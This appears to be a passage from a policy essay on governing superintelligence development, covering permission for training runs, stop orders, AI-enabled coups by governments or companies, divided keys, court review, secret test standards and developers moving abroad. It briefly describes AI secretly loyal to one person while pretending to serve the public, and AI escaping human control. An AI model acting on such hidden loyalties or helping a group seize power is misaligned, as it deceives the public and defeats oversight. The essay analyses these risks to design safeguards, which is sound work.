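| Order binds while the court considers it | 67% | All of it, 15 days earlier |
| Both of these changes | 33% | 67% |
| No run may start without permission | None | None |

Faster reporting and quicker orders help, but a developer with more chips can finish training before the order arrives. Even when the order arrives in time, the developer still has a partly trained model, which may already be very capable. Only requiring permission before a run works however short the run is, because the authority's delays then postpone the run instead of reducing the time left to stop it. The drawback is that a harmless run would start 30 days late, or 75 days late if the authority wrongly refused and the developer had to go to court.

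Approving a run before it starts can't deal with a danger that appears halfway through, so the law could also let embedded inspectors suspend a run for 72 hours while the authority decides what to do. If a 90-day run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, a needless suspension would waste about $14 million. That seems tolerable, since the whole run would cost about $430 million.

Existing oversight is slower than the law in this example. METR published its review of Anthropic's July claims about risk on 20 October, about three months later. Even GovAI's quarterly reports could miss an entire 90-day run if inspectors had no faster way to report a problem. Any proposed law could fail in the same way if the longest delays it allows add up to more than the shortest run a developer could manage.

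### Rulers who never have to leave

Some people who distrust AI companies are even more worried about giving superintelligence to a government. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A ruler whose soldiers, police and clerks were AI systems wouldn't depend on people who could refuse.

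*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how such a regime could last. The regime could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal model and continually replace its AI workforce with fresh copies, so that the workforce stayed loyal. It could also use AI to search huge amounts of data for dissenters. If one government ruled the whole world, no foreign rival could bring it down, and its constitution might survive for an extremely long time.

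The takeover could happen gradually, without a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research finding that, in recent decades, elected leaders who expand their own powers have eroded democracy more often than classic coups have. A government might start by using AI for tax collection and border control, then let it replace officials who could have refused an illegal order. The warning sign would be a series of small exceptions, such as one that bars courts from examining a security agency's AI.

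Companies pose a similar danger. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines an AI company executive and a few trusted researchers using unrestricted access to their newest model to take power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes work on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who describe AI that is secretly loyal to one person while pretending to serve the public. Government officials or foreign enemies might plant such loyalties, but the three researchers think the leaders of AI projects present the greatest risk.

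So the fear of coups is a reason to keep any single group, public or private, from both building superintelligence and deciding how to use it. It only weakly supports leaving the decision to build or halt with companies. A licensing agency that can only refuse permission has no superintelligence to seize power with, whereas a president who commanded a national AI project might. The agency could still refuse licenses to the president's critics, and the evidence of that abuse would be refusals that matched applicants' political loyalty more closely than their test results.

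A worldwide ban raises a different worry, that a few powerful countries could keep everyone else from having superintelligence forever and later build it for themselves. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a discouraging precedent. It took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years and let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, in return for a promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, and all five countries still have the weapons. A monopoly on superintelligence could be worse, because its owners might also control which inventions everyone else gets.

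This objection is much weaker while the ban also binds the countries that enforce it, because then nobody has the technology. It becomes serious when somebody decides to lift the ban. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would presumably make that decision together. Other countries could reasonably demand a say in that decision and a guaranteed share of any benefits before they sign.

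### What each safeguard costs

*Divided keys.* A government could lock a powerful model with a digital key split into five pieces, held by people in different institutions, with any four pieces enough to unlock it. If each holder had an independent 10% chance of going along with an abuse, the chance that at least four would do so is about 0.05%. Collecting four pieces usually adds little delay. If each holder has an independent 90% chance of answering within a day, at least four will do so about 92% of the time.

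The calculation fails if one leader can appoint the key-holders or bypass them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* points out that dividing power helps only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. Suppose there are three ways to stop a government from misusing a model. A court can order the datacentre's operator to switch it off, the legislature can tell the energy agency to cut the power, or the key-holders can ask the security service to cancel the government's access. A president who controls the operator, the energy agency and the security service can block all three, even if every judge, legislator and key-holder objects.

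Stopping a model should take fewer keys than starting one, so any single key holder might be allowed to suspend it for a week. That makes stopping fast but false alarms common. If each of five holders had an independent 5% chance of needlessly suspending a given project, about 23% of projects would face at least one needless suspension.

*Courts.* Waiting for a judge's approval may delay a decision by days or weeks, so an order to stop should take effect at once and be reviewed in court afterwards. But a government that wants to use a very powerful model should need a judge's approval first. The judge also has to hear from someone who disagrees. The secret American court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance usually heard only the government's side, and between 1979 and 2012 it rejected only about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications. The court's defenders say that its staff sent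 weak applications back before a judge ruled, which may be true, but outsiders had no way to check.

Publication hardly slows officials down if they are allowed to give their reasons afterwards. The authority could act on Monday and publish its order, its evidence and any dissent a month later. The main drawbacks are that publication could reveal dangerous technical details and that staff must spend time removing them.

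An emergency power that expires after 90 days does not slow the initial response, but somebody has to make the case for it again every three months. An expiry date does little good if the person who holds the power can also renew it. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. Renewal should require a vote in the legislature.

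An expiry date would be dangerous for a ban on superintelligence itself, because a deadlocked parliament could end the ban by accident. It would be better for the government's special powers to lapse unless the legislature renews them, and for the ban to stay in force unless the conditions for lifting it are met.

### Governments that hide the test

A government has one good reason to keep its tests secret, because developers could train their models to pass them. But an AI regulator could still publish its standard, meaning the requirements a model must meet and how much risk is acceptable, just as schools publish a syllabus but not the exam questions. It could let judges and a legislative committee see the tests, and publish the number of applications, approvals and refusals. The American agencies that completed the framework in August kept even the standard secret.

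Secret criteria make favouritism easy, because outsiders can't tell why two similar models got different decisions. Secrecy may also hide incompetence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could easily verify. An official who refuses to explain a decision may therefore have no good explanation for it. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public, because people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements they can't examine.

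That applies to companies as well as governments. When METR prepared its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. Some of what companies withhold would help their rivals, so a fair remedy would be for an independent official, rather than the company, to rule on each redaction. This might delay publication by a week or two, but it wouldn't delay a decision because the regulator would already have the full version.

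### Companies that move abroad

A developer that can't get permission at home might try another country. A finished model is easy to move. One with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send to another continent in about 27 minutes. Training capacity is much harder to move because a large datacentre takes a year or more to build, though the developer may be able to rent an existing one. Regulators should look for a company whose spending on computers keeps rising while the training runs it declares at home get smaller, or whose senior researchers start moving to the same foreign city.

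The simplest remedy is to apply the rule to the company, wherever it trains its models. American law has banned American companies from bribing foreign officials since 1977, wherever they pay the bribe, and a licensing law could similarly cover training runs by a developer's foreign subsidiaries and contractors. It should count the total computation across all sites, or a developer could escape the law by doing half the training in Texas and the rest in Abu Dhabi. Export controls on model weights and chips would also help.

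None of this would stop a founder from resigning, emigrating and starting a new company. Shipowners did something similar when they began registering their vessels in countries with lax rules, and port authorities responded by inspecting visiting ships whatever flag they flew. Governments could likewise ban the sale of models trained abroad without permission. Port inspections work because ships have to dock somewhere, but a company that built superintelligence for its own use might never need to sell it. Stopping such a company would take an agreement between governments and some way to monitor the chips.

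### Questions to ask of any proposal

A "yes" to any of these questions is a warning that the power hasn't really moved or that its new holder could abuse it. In the United States in December 2026, the answer to each of the first five was yes.

1. Can a large training run legally start when the authority has said nothing?
2. Can a developer use a finished model for its own research without permission?
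3. Can a run finish before an order to stop it takes effect?
4. Can a developer choose, pay or dismiss its inspectors?
5. Can a developer decide how much of the inspectors' evidence the public sees?
6. Can a developer do abroad what it would need permission to do at home?
7. Can the authority refuse permission without a published standard, or without giving a court its reasons?
8. Can one leader control everyone who could stop the government from misusing a model?
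9. Can officials renew their own emergency powers?
10. Can the countries that enforce a ban lift it for themselves alone?
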